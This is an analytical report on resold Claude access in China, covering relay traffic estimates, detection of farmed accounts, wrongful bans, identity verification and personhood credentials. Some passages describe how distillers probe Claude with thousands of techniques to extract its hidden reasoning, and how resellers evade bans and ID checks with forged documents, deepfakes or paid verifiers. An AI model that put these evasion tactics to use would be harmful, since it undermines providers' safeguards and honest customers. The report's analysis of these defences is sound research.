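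These numbers show growing interest among programmers but don't measure how much people use the programs. Ten projects had 89 per cent of all the "stars" that GitHub users give to projects they like, so most of the others may have few users. A search in 2026 also misses older projects since deleted, which makes the growth look faster than it was. Hou and colleagues left out routes that rely only on paid subscriptions, and their most common sources include DeepSeek and Qwen, which people in China can use without a relay.

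### Offices, forums and websites

The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that six of the roughly 30 tenants in an ordinary office building in Beijing's Haidian District sell access to Claude and similar services, according to one occupant. Haidian is full of universities and technology companies, which makes it about the likeliest place in China to find such firms, so the building's share of resellers cannot be applied to other districts.

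Tens of thousands of resellers reportedly operate in China, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), an Indian news agency's summary of a report in the South Korean newspaper The Chosun. IANS doesn't explain how the number was reached, and it misdates Anthropic's February accusation to March. Team Cymru's 80,000 servers don't confirm the figure, though the two look compatible, because one firm may run many servers and many servers belong to no firm.

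The same summary describes resellers who register shell companies outside China, including some in the United States, and use them to get corporate contracts with Anthropic or Amazon. A count of fraudulent accounts would not include these resellers until the provider discovered who was behind the companies. They might also have large allowances, as the holders of stolen corporate accounts do.

Lenhard tracks the prices of 49 relays and finds median discounts of 94 to 98 per cent at the ten cheapest. He also cites the website traffic of the ten busiest as evidence that they are not fringe operations. Website visits measure interest better than use. Someone may visit several sites to compare prices and buy nothing, while a customer's coding tool can send thousands of requests through the API without opening the relay's website.

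The forum posts that Lenhard quotes are even less reliable. One poster claims that distillation is an industry worth several billion yuan and that big participants earn hundreds of thousands a day. The poster also claims to have received 20 terabytes of traffic on the first day online, which would be 5 trillion tokens at four bytes per token. OpenRouter, which serves millions of people, was handling about 7 trillion tokens a day in the summer. The poster was probably exaggerating or counting something other than text sent to models.

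Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) examines the market through cryptocurrency payments, so it would miss customers who pay through WeChat or Alipay.

### Converting 81 gigabytes into tokens

Team Cymru's traffic data come closest to measuring use. The 304 relays it examined were on rented servers in the United States. Over eight days in late August, addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes to them and downloaded more than 7 terabytes. Seventeen of the relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4 gigabytes, apparently over the same eight days. Markovic gives that period only for the group as a whole.

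A token of plain English is about four characters, or four bytes, so 81 gigabytes would be about 20 billion tokens, or 2.5 billion a day across the 17 relays. At the rough official price of $5 per million tokens used earlier for Claude's coding tool, these eight days of use would have cost about $100,000.

The number of tokens could be lower, because each request carries addressing and formatting as well as text, and an image uses far more bytes per token than English does. Chinese characters usually take three bytes each.

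The total could also be higher than the estimated 20 billion tokens. BestHub's *What We Found in 428 AI Relay Services* summarises an experiment in which researchers set up 40 relays with weak passwords and watched strangers use them. The relays processed more than 20 billion tokens but generated only 13 gigabytes of data, or about two thirds of a byte per token. At that ratio, 81 gigabytes would be about 125 billion tokens. The summary doesn't explain the low ratio. The researchers may have measured compressed data, or the software may have relied on the provider to store earlier parts of a conversation instead of resending them. The estimate of 20 billion is therefore reasonable for uncompressed English text, but it is a maximum only if the requests were in fact sent as uncompressed English text.

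Team Cymru could not read the requests, so it could not determine whether they were part of a distillation campaign. The relays uploaded 58 times as much as they downloaded. Ordinary coding agents would produce that ratio, because they resend files and instructions at every step. A laboratory that wanted long answers to train on would presumably have downloaded more. The 20 billion tokens amount to about 235,000 requests, or 29,000 a day, at the October average of 86,200 tokens per agent request on OpenRouter. That daily figure is about 1 per cent of the peak traffic Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

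### Why 17 relays cannot stand for 80,000

If each of the 80,000 relays sent as much to Anthropic as the average of the 17 that Team Cymru saw contacting it directly, together they would send about 360 trillion tokens a month. Markovic's account implies that those 17 belonged to the group of 304, in which case the other 287 sent nothing directly to Anthropic. Averaging the 81 gigabytes over all 304 relays lowers the estimate to 20 trillion tokens a month.

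Even the lower figure assumes that the group of 304 is typical. Team Cymru presumably had a reason to examine it, and heavy traffic would be an obvious one. If most of the 80,000 servers are idle or serve a few friends, the true average would be far below this group's. The 80,000 also may not all have been running at the same time, since the number grew as scanning continued.

Other evidence suggests a higher estimate. The 81 gigabytes are less than 1 per cent of the 14 terabytes that users uploaded to the group. Some of the remaining traffic may have reached Claude through Amazon, Google, residential proxies or another relay. Some may have gone to OpenAI or to Chinese models, including models that a relay had secretly substituted for Claude, and some may have had nothing to do with AI. If all 14 terabytes were prompts, and the other relays were equally busy, the 80,000 relays would handle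 about 3,500 trillion tokens a month, more than seventeen times OpenRouter's traffic in the summer.

Chains of relays would inflate that total, because a request that passes through two relays appears in the traffic of both but reaches the provider only once. In an experiment summarised by BestHub, researchers leaked a key to their own relay, and within days at least seven other relays were using it to serve their customers.

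### What share of use passes through relays

Calculating the resellers' share also requires Anthropic's total usage, which none of these investigations gives. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study of how relay customers can learn about one another's prompts, provides the nearest substitute. It cites OpenRouter's report of more than 200 trillion tokens a month and an independent model that put OpenRouter's earlier traffic at about 2 per cent of worldwide use. If OpenRouter's share was still 2 per cent when it reached 200 trillion, the world was using about 10,000 trillion tokens a month.

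Estimating Claude's total use requires another assumption. Vantage estimated that on 26 August, in the same part of the month as Team Cymru's measurements, OpenRouter sent 511 billion tokens to the two Amazon services that sell Claude. The 17 relays sent about half of 1 per cent as much per day. If OpenRouter also carried 2 per cent of all Claude use, and the two Amazon services account for nearly all of its Claude traffic, then Claude was handling roughly 770 trillion tokens a month. The 2 per cent could easily be several times too high or too low, because developers who like to switch models may prefer or avoid Claude.

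| Traffic counted | Tokens a month | Share of Claude use, if the total is 770 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek at their average rates, 3,500 tokens per exchange | 0.3 trillion | 0.04% |
| The same exchanges at 86,200 tokens each | 7 trillion | 0.9% |
| 80,000 relays at the average of the 304 | 20 trillion | 2.6% |
| 80,000 relays at the average of the 17 | 360 trillion | 47% |

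The last row implies that resale makes up nearly half of Anthropic's traffic, which is a good reason to reject the scaling that produced it. Anthropic is unlikely to overlook that much resale, especially since it can see direct connections to its API best. Without that row, the estimates range from 0.04 to about 3 per cent of Claude use, or from about 0.003 to 0.2 per cent of all AI use.

This evidence does not support a defensible estimate of the resale market's share of total use. The range of 0.04 to 3 per cent is usable only as a provisional assumption, because its lower end leaves out every retail customer and its upper end depends on one group of relays and a guess at Claude's total use. The true share could lie above 3 per cent if most relay traffic reaches Claude through cloud providers and shell companies. Anthropic could settle much of the question by publishing the total tokens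 it served in a month and the tokens it served that month to accounts it later closed for resale.

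## Detecting linked accounts and closing them

To close a relay's accounts, a provider must first find them among millions of others. Each may look like an ordinary customer's account, so investigators look across accounts for features that strangers are unlikely to share.

### Signals that link accounts

Payment cards and network addresses are the simplest of these features. A provider can treat each shared card or address as a link between two accounts, then search for large groups joined by several links. It helps to start from accounts the provider has already closed. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had traced one account's logins to proxies that a banned account farm had also used. This account was the relay mentioned earlier with more than a dozen customers, and it also had a randomly generated email address.

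Timing can link accounts that have separate cards and addresses. When one program spreads requests over many accounts, the accounts tend to start and stop together, as Anthropic observed in the traffic it attributed to DeepSeek. Timing can also suggest which country the users are in. The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), in *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」*, reports that a Singapore account lost access because of its activity on a Sunday in September, when people in China were working to make up for the Mid-Autumn holiday. The article relies on unnamed sources and does not explain how they knew what triggered the ban.

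Prompts are a third kind of signal. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that somebody is collecting training data.

Anthropic also relies on request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a prompt, but has not published which details it uses. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. It saw nearly half the traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, but this alone proves little because ordinary customers try new models quickly too.

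All of these signals can have innocent explanations.

| Shared feature | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Payment card | A company pays for its employees' accounts |
| Network address | The users work in one office or use the same privacy service |
| Timing | Many customers schedule the same task for the same hour |
| Prompt wording | An app adds the same instructions to every user's request |

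### What mixed traffic hides

Repeated prompts are harder to spot when a relay mixes a laboratory's requests with those of students and programmers. If a laboratory spreads 30,000 versions of one prompt over 300 accounts, each account sends 100, enough to stand out. If a relay spreads them over a shared pool of 20,000 accounts, each sends only one or two, among hundreds of unrelated requests. No single account then looks suspicious, though the provider can still find the pattern by comparing prompts across all accounts. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also warns that mixed traffic can make malicious activity hard to detect.

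Mixing different customers' requests in the same accounts does not hide a payment card or proxy that the accounts share. It can even help the provider, because one careless customer may expose the whole pool of accounts. When Anthropic investigated Alibaba's alleged accounts, it found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in some of them.

Prompts are least useful for finding retail customers. A programmer who uses a relay to fix a bug sends much the same text as one who pays Anthropic directly. Even the studio behind the fake dating profiles used instructions that, according to Anthropic, read like those of an ordinary role-playing app. A provider trying to detect resale in general therefore has to rely mostly on payments, addresses and timing, but offices and families produce the same signals.

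### Why an accurate detector closes honest accounts

Farmed accounts are rare among a large provider's customers, so a detector with even a small error rate will wrongly flag many honest accounts. For example, if 20,000 of 10 million accounts are farmed, a detector that catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest will flag 19,000 farmed accounts and 9,980 honest ones.

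| | Accounts | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Farmed | 20,000 | 19,000 |
| Honest | 9,980,000 | 9,980 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 28,980 |

About a third of the closures, 34 per cent, are mistakes, although the detector is right about 99.9 per cent of honest accounts.

The provider can do much better by requiring a second signal. If 90 per cent of farmed accounts show it but only 1 per cent of honest ones do, and the two signals are independent, the provider closes 17,100 farmed accounts and about 100 honest ones. But real signals are seldom independent. Colleagues who share a company card probably share an office network too, so the second signal may wrongly flag the same honest accounts as the first. Such mistakes would close the accounts of whole groups at once. *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*, a post on a site for programmers, points to recent reports of companies whose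 whole organisation lost access to Claude.

Anthropic says its newest classifiers, which detect attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, have a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent. That rate is per request, whereas the 0.1 per cent in the example is per account. If the rate were exactly 0.1 per cent and errors were independent, an honest programmer who sent 1,000 requests would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A provider that banned people at the first alarm would lose most of its heavy users. If it waited for ten alarms in 1,000 requests, it would wrongly ban about one in nine million honest users who sent that many. But waiting would not protect a developer whose legitimate work resembles distillation, because that work would set off the alarm repeatedly.

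### How fast a pool must replace its accounts

An operator whose accounts keep getting closed needs a steady supply of new ones. When the number of open accounts is stable, it equals the number of new accounts per day multiplied by their average lifetime in days. An operator needs 2,000 new accounts a day to maintain 20,000 that last ten days on average. If the provider cuts that lifetime to five days, the operator needs 4,000 a day.

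The cost depends on the kind of account. At the 29 cents calculated earlier for a successful phone verification, replacing 2,000 accounts a day costs $580. *Half the ‘AI APIs’ You’re Buying Are Lying to You* (2026), an anonymous blog post about the relay market, puts replacement accounts at $7 to $20 each, or $14,000 to $40,000 a day for 2,000. It also gives a typical account lifetime of one to three months. With that lifetime, the same pool would need only about 220 to 670 new accounts a day.

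Early closure hurts subscription resellers more than people who farm free credit. A farmed account can use up its $5 credit within an hour, so closing it the next day saves the provider nothing. A $200 monthly subscription closed after ten days costs the reseller $20 a day instead of about $7, unless the provider refunds the unused part.

The Chinese journalist Xu (许, 2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic closed some distillation accounts less than two hours after the activity began. If every account in the pool lasted only two hours, the operator would need 240,000 new ones a day, far more than any known farm produces. But Anthropic reported that speed only for some accounts, and blatant distillation is easier to recognise than resold coding help.

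The formula also assumes that accounts are closed at a steady rate. Anthropic instead tries to attribute a group of accounts to one organisation and close them together, which forces the operator to replace the whole pool at once unless it has a spare. The first pool allegedly run by Alibaba had nearly 5,000 accounts, and when Anthropic banned it, the traffic quickly moved to a second.

Many violators also pay for a lot of use before a provider catches them. In the first nine months of 2026, 5 to 7 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came from customers it later found in breach of its policies or commercial terms. *Claude封号简史*, a history of Claude bans in China published by TMTPost (钛媒体), takes this share from the company's stock market filing and converts it to $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. The share covers every kind of violation and omits resellers who were never caught, so it does not measure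 resale, but it suggests that the earlier provisional range of 0.04 to 3 per cent of Claude use may be too low. If resale accounted for more than about half of the violators' spending, its share would exceed 3 per cent.

### Making Claude's answers less useful to copy

Since closures alone do not stop distillation, Anthropic has also tried to reduce what a fraudulent account can collect. In February it tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it called the routes that account farmers exploited most. Its later measures protect the reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers, and users now see summaries of it. According to Xu, Anthropic found that a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on a coding test, compared with 71.8 per cent for one trained on summaries.

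Distillers responded by trying to trick Claude into revealing the full text. One laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. A common step in such tricks is editing the conversation that precedes Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic has since blocked on its newer models for API accounts created after 31 August 2026. Its classifiers block other attempts. Anthropic also tightens usage limits on accounts that make repeated attempts, and since 24 September it has charged their owners for blocked requests.

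Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the new methods cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. Xu specifies that the figure refers to reasoning data. It does not imply a similar fall in resale, because a relay customer who wants working code does not need Claude's full reasoning. For a throttle, the tighter limits are more relevant than the protected reasoning. A limit reduces a suspect's use without completely cutting off an honest customer, so a provider can apply it on weaker evidence than a ban would require.

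The defences can also hurt honest customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that Anthropic may block a legitimate request and still charge for it.

### How the resale market responded to three crackdowns

Anthropic added weekly caps to Claude subscriptions in August 2025. A cap limits how much a reseller can get from each plan, so it should have raised resale prices or led resellers to buy more plans. The effect on prices is unknown because no published price series seems to cover the weeks before and after. The caps evidently did not end the trade. The anonymous blog post describes operators who, throughout 2025, sold groups of five strangers shared access to a $200 plan for about $55 each.

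The restrictions on third-party software in 2026 seem to have hurt resellers more. They had been connecting their own programs to subscriptions meant for Anthropic's coding tool. On 9 January, according to the post, Anthropic began checking that the tool was genuine, and monthly revenue at two large resellers fell by 60 to 80 per cent. Details of the check leaked in March, and some operators briefly returned. Anthropic then began billing separately for use through outside software, and in April it cut off 135,000 copies of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent.

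The post cites no evidence for the revenue figures, and it gives the timing of the fall as one month in one place and two weeks in another. It also calls OpenClaw a tool for sharing subscriptions, but Anthropic describes it as coding software. Many of the 135,000 copies may have belonged to people using their own plans.

Team Cymru's scan suggests that subscriptions were still being resold months after the post declared the practice "effectively dead" in May. Most of the relays Team Cymru first confirmed ran sub2api, which, Markovic reports, includes a layer that converts subscriptions into API access. Some of those servers may have used other companies' subscriptions, so the scan does not prove that resale of Claude plans fully recovered. Most likely, the January check caused a sharp drop in resale, and new software then made up at least part of it.

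The bans in China have mostly changed how people reach Claude. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes users who lost their accounts without warning despite taking precautions, and relays that grew by offering professionals steadier access. TMTPost reports that one user recovered a banned account in 2024 but afterwards dared to use only relays. Bans on individuals can therefore bring relays more business. Relay customers still face interruptions, and Okta notes that some sellers offer support when a provider closes an account.

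Prices stayed low even after Anthropic tightened its checks on identity, cards and location. In August 2026, Pixel Magazine's *Mercado cinzento na China vende Claude a 10% do preço oficial* (2026) put resold access at about a tenth of the official price, but that figure comes from Qian, so it does not independently confirm Qian's price range. The usual rate is one yuan per dollar of use, which the first resellers of OpenAI access also charged years earlier, according to the anonymous post. The crackdowns may still have raised resellers' costs, because resellers can offset higher costs by substituting cheaper models.

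In September 2026 Anthropic extended its enforcement to customers of Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in Greater China. According to Leiphone, the two companies' Chinese sales staff had asked people in Africa and the Americas to help open accounts abroad, but Anthropic now looked at who was using the accounts. Some customers refused to pay their bills after losing access, and Leiphone estimates that the companies could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. In early October IANS still described the underground market as rapidly expanding, though the underlying reporting may predate the September closures.

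Closures were still uneven in November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that some users lost their accounts after verifying their identity with Chinese passports, while others could still use Claude.

### Sharing indicators between companies

Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud companies and authorities, and that industry partners helped confirm some of its February attributions. In the dating-app case, the studio had used other companies' models to suggest replies and make profile pictures, so Anthropic passed its findings to those companies. It also told Apple and Google how the studio had got its apps past their reviews.

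Team Cymru gave the affected AI providers the addresses of the relays it had found. Such a list helps a provider only with relays that contact it directly, and just 17 of the 304 relays that Team Cymru examined closely contacted Anthropic directly. The other addresses might be more useful to cloud companies or to the networks that host the relays. The list also soon goes out of date, because an operator can rent a new server.

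Sharing reports between providers can also spread mistakes. If several providers closed an honest customer's accounts because of one company's false alarm, the customer would lose access to every one of those services. A provider can reduce that risk by treating an outside report as one signal among several.

Public disclosure reaches companies outside these private arrangements, but resellers read it too. TMTPost reports that less than four hours after Anthropic published its October post, a Chinese AI blogger pointed out that ordinary users could also learn something from it about how to avoid a ban. According to TechInformed, Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at RAND, has suggested that the February disclosure may also have been meant to build a case against Chinese purchases of advanced chips.

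Companies also have a financial reason not to act. Anthropic said publicly that it turned away meaningful revenue, involving trillions of tokens, by refusing distillers' traffic. A competitor that does nothing may gain those customers. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu gave up on its Fable model because of the safeguards and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose protections Zhipu's staff considered weaker.

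### Wrongful bans and appeals

Anthropic's bans rose nearly eightfold in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives the figures for late 2024. Later editions of the same page, titled *System Trust and Reporting* (2025, updated January 2026 and July 2026), give the figures for later periods. No AI Lockout, a campaign by people who have lost access to AI services, reproduces the appeal figures for late 2025.

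| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

These bans cover all violations, from abusive content to living in an unsupported country, and Anthropic does not publish how many involved resale or account farming.

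Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans on appeal in late 2025, about 3 per cent of the appeals. In the first half of 2026 it reversed 42,000, or nearly 11 per cent. The higher rate could mean that the larger sweeps caught more honest people, that reviewers became more lenient, or both.

The 42,000 reversals are 0.4 per cent of the 11.4 million bans, far below the third in the illustrative example. But 0.4 per cent is not necessarily the error rate, because some wronged users never appeal and reviewers may reject valid appeals by mistake. Accounts that a farmer opened in bulk and never used also add to the number of bans without producing appeals. Still, if a third of the bans had been mistakes, 3.8 million people would have wrongly lost their accounts and at least nine in ten of them would not have appealed. That seems unlikely for paying customers but possible for people who had tried a free account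 once.

Some successful appeals also come from people who did break the rules. In August 2024, an appeal template circulated on a Chinese forum. It had the writer claim to be an American on a business trip to China. TMTPost reports that one user got an account back with it.

The same history shows how confusing linked bans can be. In January 2025 a user who had subscribed for more than a year lost an account, appealed, and opened another with the same card and network connection. Anthropic closed the new account within a minute of payment and refunded the money. It then restored the old account with an apology, and a new subscription with the same card and connection worked normally. Another user avoided writing to Claude in Chinese for fear of a ban, but eventually lost the account because Anthropic's system judged the user to be under 18.

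Users can appeal only while logged in to the banned account, according to Anthropic's help page. gck1's *Petition Calls for Anthropic to Implement Fair Account Ban Appeals Process* describes a petition asking the company to have people review bans and to restore legitimate accounts. Manual review would be slow after a large sweep. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. If all 9,980 honest customers in the illustrative example appealed, they would add four and a half days' worth of appeals at once. Many of them might not get an answer until the emergency throttle had ended.

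## Identity checks on account holders

Closing an account achieves little if its owner can open another the next day with a new phone number and a new card. To make a ban or a personal limit last, a provider has to recognise people who come back. Anthropic and OpenAI now ask some customers to pass a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies a customer's identity using documents, a live selfie or company records.

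### What a check can establish

An identity check can establish that a customer is a real person, who that person is, or whether they already have an account. Only a check for existing accounts limits how many one person can hold. One person can pass a live selfie check for fifty accounts, because each selfie shows only that a real person was in front of the camera. A provider that also reads the name on a passport knows who the customer is, but it will still open fifty accounts for that person unless it compares each new customer with earlier ones. A check for existing accounts doesn't have to identify anyone. Some countries prevent people from voting twice by marking voters' fingers with ink, which doesn't reveal their names.

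| Check | Real person? | Which person? | Existing account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent to a phone | Weak evidence | No | Only if the number is the same |
| Payment card | Weak evidence | The name on the card, at most | Only if the card is the same |
| Photo ID and live selfie | Yes, unless faked | Yes | Only if the provider compares customers |
| Personhood credential | Yes | No | Yes, for each issuer |

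A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person and has only one such credential. It doesn't reveal who the holder is. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed it in *Personhood credentials* (2024), partly because, they argue, one person can too easily get many phone numbers, email addresses or even hardware security keys for these older checks to show that two customers are different people.

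A provider that looks for duplicate customers only by comparing document numbers could accept the same person three times, because one person may own a passport, a driving licence and a national identity card. Comparing faces avoids this but produces false matches. Suppose the provider has 10 million verified customers and its software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. Each honest newcomer would then match about ten existing customers. Even with one error in a billion comparisons, the software would wrongly flag about one newcomer in a hundred.

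### Anthropic's photo ID and selfie

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government photo ID and a live selfie in April 2026. The check usually takes at most five minutes, according to TechNode's *Claude puts up a wall as ID checks complicate access* (2026), and Anthropic introduced it gradually instead of requiring it of everyone. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may be prompted when they try to reach certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. EconoTimes reports that access from an unsupported region can also lead to a check. Users may not learn which of these applied to them.

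The customer needs the physical identity document and a phone with a camera. Anthropic refuses photocopies, screenshots and digital driving licences. In June its instructions still allowed a webcam and covered only individuals. By August Anthropic had added a check for organisations, which must give their legal name, address and registration number, along with the applicant's photo ID.

Persona, an identity-check company, collects and keeps the documents and selfies. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and can view them on Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but says it does not copy the images. According to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*, Persona also collects facial geometry templates, which are measurements of the face that software can compare. Anthropic wrote these practices into a privacy policy that took effect on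 8 July and applies to Free, Pro and Max accounts.

Anthropic's page does not limit each person to one verified account. It says the company uses the data only to confirm who customers are, and does not say whether Persona compares new faces with the faces of banned users. Without such a comparison, the check cannot cap how many accounts a person opens, though it can make each one more expensive to open.

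The check also misses many of the people it should catch. In a note of thanks at the end of the article on relay services, Qian mentions still being able to use Claude from mainland China through a Singapore connection without triggering the check. This is only one person's experience, but it is firsthand, unlike most claims about this market.

### OpenAI's one-verification rule

OpenAI has required organisations to verify with a government ID for access to its more advanced models since April 2025, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* states that an individual "can verify only one account or organization" and that repeated attempts may lead to blocked access. OpenAI does not explain how it recognises repeated attempts.

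The rule limits only the number of verified accounts a person can hold. A customer who fails or never takes the check keeps access to the products and models the account already had. One person could therefore hold a verified account and ten unverified ones. To use the rule in an emergency throttle, OpenAI would have to cut usage on unverified accounts to almost nothing. Otherwise, people could get around the throttle by adding more of them.

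OpenAI also sometimes asks ordinary users for ID, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company makes no exceptions. It may ask organisations for a tax number and official records. These records can show that a company exists and that the applicant is authorised to act for it, but they reveal little about how many people use the account or whether those people are employees or outsiders who pay for access.

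### Forged documents and synthetic faces

A fraudster can show the camera a forged document or feed it a face that software has generated or altered. Qian writes that AI services can produce fake IDs good enough to pass checks on major platforms and that criminals have used deepfakes to pass face checks remotely. Adler and colleagues made the same point in 2024 and added that criminals can buy photographs of real people holding their passports. There is good evidence that these methods have worked somewhere, but none of these sources reports testing them against Claude's check, so their success rate there is unknown.

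The Russian security site SecurityLab, in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (2026), describes forum discussions among Chinese users about services that forge documents with AI. Participants complain about the image quality and warn that the people running these services may be collecting their customers' photographs.

In the first half of 2026, Persona analysed more than 27 million selfies that it had rejected as fraudulent for clients in many industries, according to SecurityLab's summary of the company's own figures. About 86 per cent were attempts to show the camera a fake image or some other imitation of a live person. In 76.5 per cent of the attempts, the fraudster did not use AI-generated images, so older tricks still make up most of what Persona catches. The figures do not measure how often fraud succeeds because they cover only rejected selfies. They would exclude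 a deepfake good enough to pass the check, as well as a real person who took the selfie honestly and then sold the account.

### Recruited verifiers

Better detection of fakes doesn't stop a real person with a genuine passport from passing the check. According to Qian, agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America and pay people there to complete it. Qian's only support is a footnote to "informal conversations and desk research". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* repeats the claim and credits it to Qian, so it adds no evidence.

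In a later report, SecurityLab relays an article in the Indonesian outlet Tirto about a viral post on RedNote, a Chinese social network. The poster claimed to have ridden 1,500 kilometres by motorcycle from Bali to Sumatra and offered villagers cash to verify Claude accounts for resale. Nobody has independently confirmed that any such deal went through. The Hong Kong outlet HK01 found advertisements for Claude accounts registered to Indonesians, at 350 to 2,400 yuan (about $49 to $336) depending on the plan. The sellers did not promise that the accounts would stay active. These advertisements are fair evidence that people are trying to sell verified accounts, but weak evidence that the accounts work or that villagers were paid for them.

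Account prices suggest that selective identity checks create little demand for recruited people until they cover most new accounts. Since Anthropic checks only some accounts, a relay operator can abandon any account that receives a prompt and use another. An ordinary replacement account cost $7 to $20, according to the anonymous blog post cited earlier. If Anthropic prompts a share *p* of new accounts, the operator has to buy an average of 1/(1 − *p*) accounts for each one it keeps. At $20 an account, the cost per account kept reaches $49, the price of the cheapest verified account, only when *p* is about 59 per cent. At $7, *p* would have to be about 86 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the two prices may include different subscriptions and a prompt may come after the operator has paid for a plan.

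### The Worldcoin precedent

The best-documented case of people selling a proof of identity comes from Worldcoin, now called World, which scans people's irises and gives each person a single World ID. In May 2023, before Worldcoin's cryptocurrency had launched, the Chinese outlet BlockBeats reported that people in China, where Worldcoin did not operate, were buying iris scans from Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30. Qian treats this as a model for the trade in Claude verifications.

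Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* pointed out that BlockBeats did not establish whether the iris scans were genuine or whether anyone had registered with them. Worldcoin told Gizmodo that the sellers were trading verified World IDs, not iris scans (*OpenAI Founder’s Worldcoin Reportedly Perpetuates Black Market for Iris Data*). It told The Block that people had received incentives to sign up for an ID that then went to somebody else's app, and put the number at "a few hundred instances" (*Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market*, 2023).

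So Worldcoin itself confirmed that people had been recruited to pass an in-person check and hand over the result. BlockBeats is the only source for the $30 price. The confirmed scale was small: even 500 cases would have been about 0.03 per cent of the 1.7 million people who had signed up by then. But Worldcoin could count only the cases it had detected, and it had reason to keep the number low. The case resembles account resale more closely than a trade in stolen iris images would, because the Orb correctly scanned a real person and the fraud took place afterwards.

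### How a personhood credential works

Adler and colleagues proposed a way for a website to limit what each person can do without learning who they are. In the first of two stages, enrolment, an issuer such as a government checks that someone is a real person who has not already received a credential from it, perhaps by requiring a tax number, a passport or a visit in person. The issuer then puts a credential on the person's phone or computer and keeps as little information about them as it can.

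The holder can then use the credential at any website that accepts it. The holder's software sends the site a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that the holder has a valid credential and has not yet used it on that site, without revealing anything else. The site also receives a pseudonym, a label that stays the same whenever that credential returns. One way to produce the label is to combine a secret number in the credential with the site's name. The same person always gets the same label at Anthropic and a different one at OpenAI, and the two companies cannot match the labels even if they compare records with each other and with the issuer.

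Suppose a student in Toronto enrols with her province and uses her credential to open a Claude account. Anthropic learns only that a person with label 7F3 has joined. If she tries to open a second account with the same credential, Anthropic sees the same label and can refuse. If Anthropic bans her, the ban applies to the label, so she can't get around it with a new phone number or card. A provider could instead allow three accounts per credential, as long as the number was fixed.

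This would change the economics of account farming far more than a selfie check does. The operator in the earlier example needs 2,000 new accounts a day to keep 20,000 open. If every account needs a different person and a ban permanently excludes that person, the operator has to recruit 730,000 people a year. No source describes recruitment near that scale.

However, one person may get a credential from each issuer, and Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers so that no single body can shut someone out of the internet. A person with credentials from three issuers could open three accounts at each provider that accepts all of them. If three companies sell the same model and each counts separately, the person has nine allowances for it. This is hard to correct because the privacy protection gives the sellers unrelated labels for the same person, so they cannot add up that person's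 use. They could agree to share a single label for a throttle, but that would have to be designed before the emergency, and it would give up some of the privacy that makes the credentials attractive.

A provider also cannot tell from a credential what its holder does after logging in. People can rent out or share an account that they opened honestly. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a site lets each credential open many accounts. They compare these with existing services in which people solve puzzles meant to keep bots out of websites, for a fraction of a cent per puzzle. An employer or a criminal gang could also force people to enrol, and the provider could not distinguish their proof from one given freely.

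### What has been deployed

Some credentials of this kind existed when the proposal appeared. The government of British Columbia was issuing a similar one, and Worldcoin had about 6 million sign-ups. Proof of Humanity had only roughly 17,000 members in 2022, and Idena had several thousand.

World has since grown much faster than the others. It reported about 17.9 million sign-ups in April 2026, around 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). EconoTimes reported that by October people in more than 150 countries could download the World ID app, but they still had to visit an Orb to get what World calls proof of human. World says the Orb photographs the eyes and face, turns the images into a code that shows whether the person has enrolled before, sends the encrypted images to the person's phone,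 and deletes its own copies (reproduced in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*).

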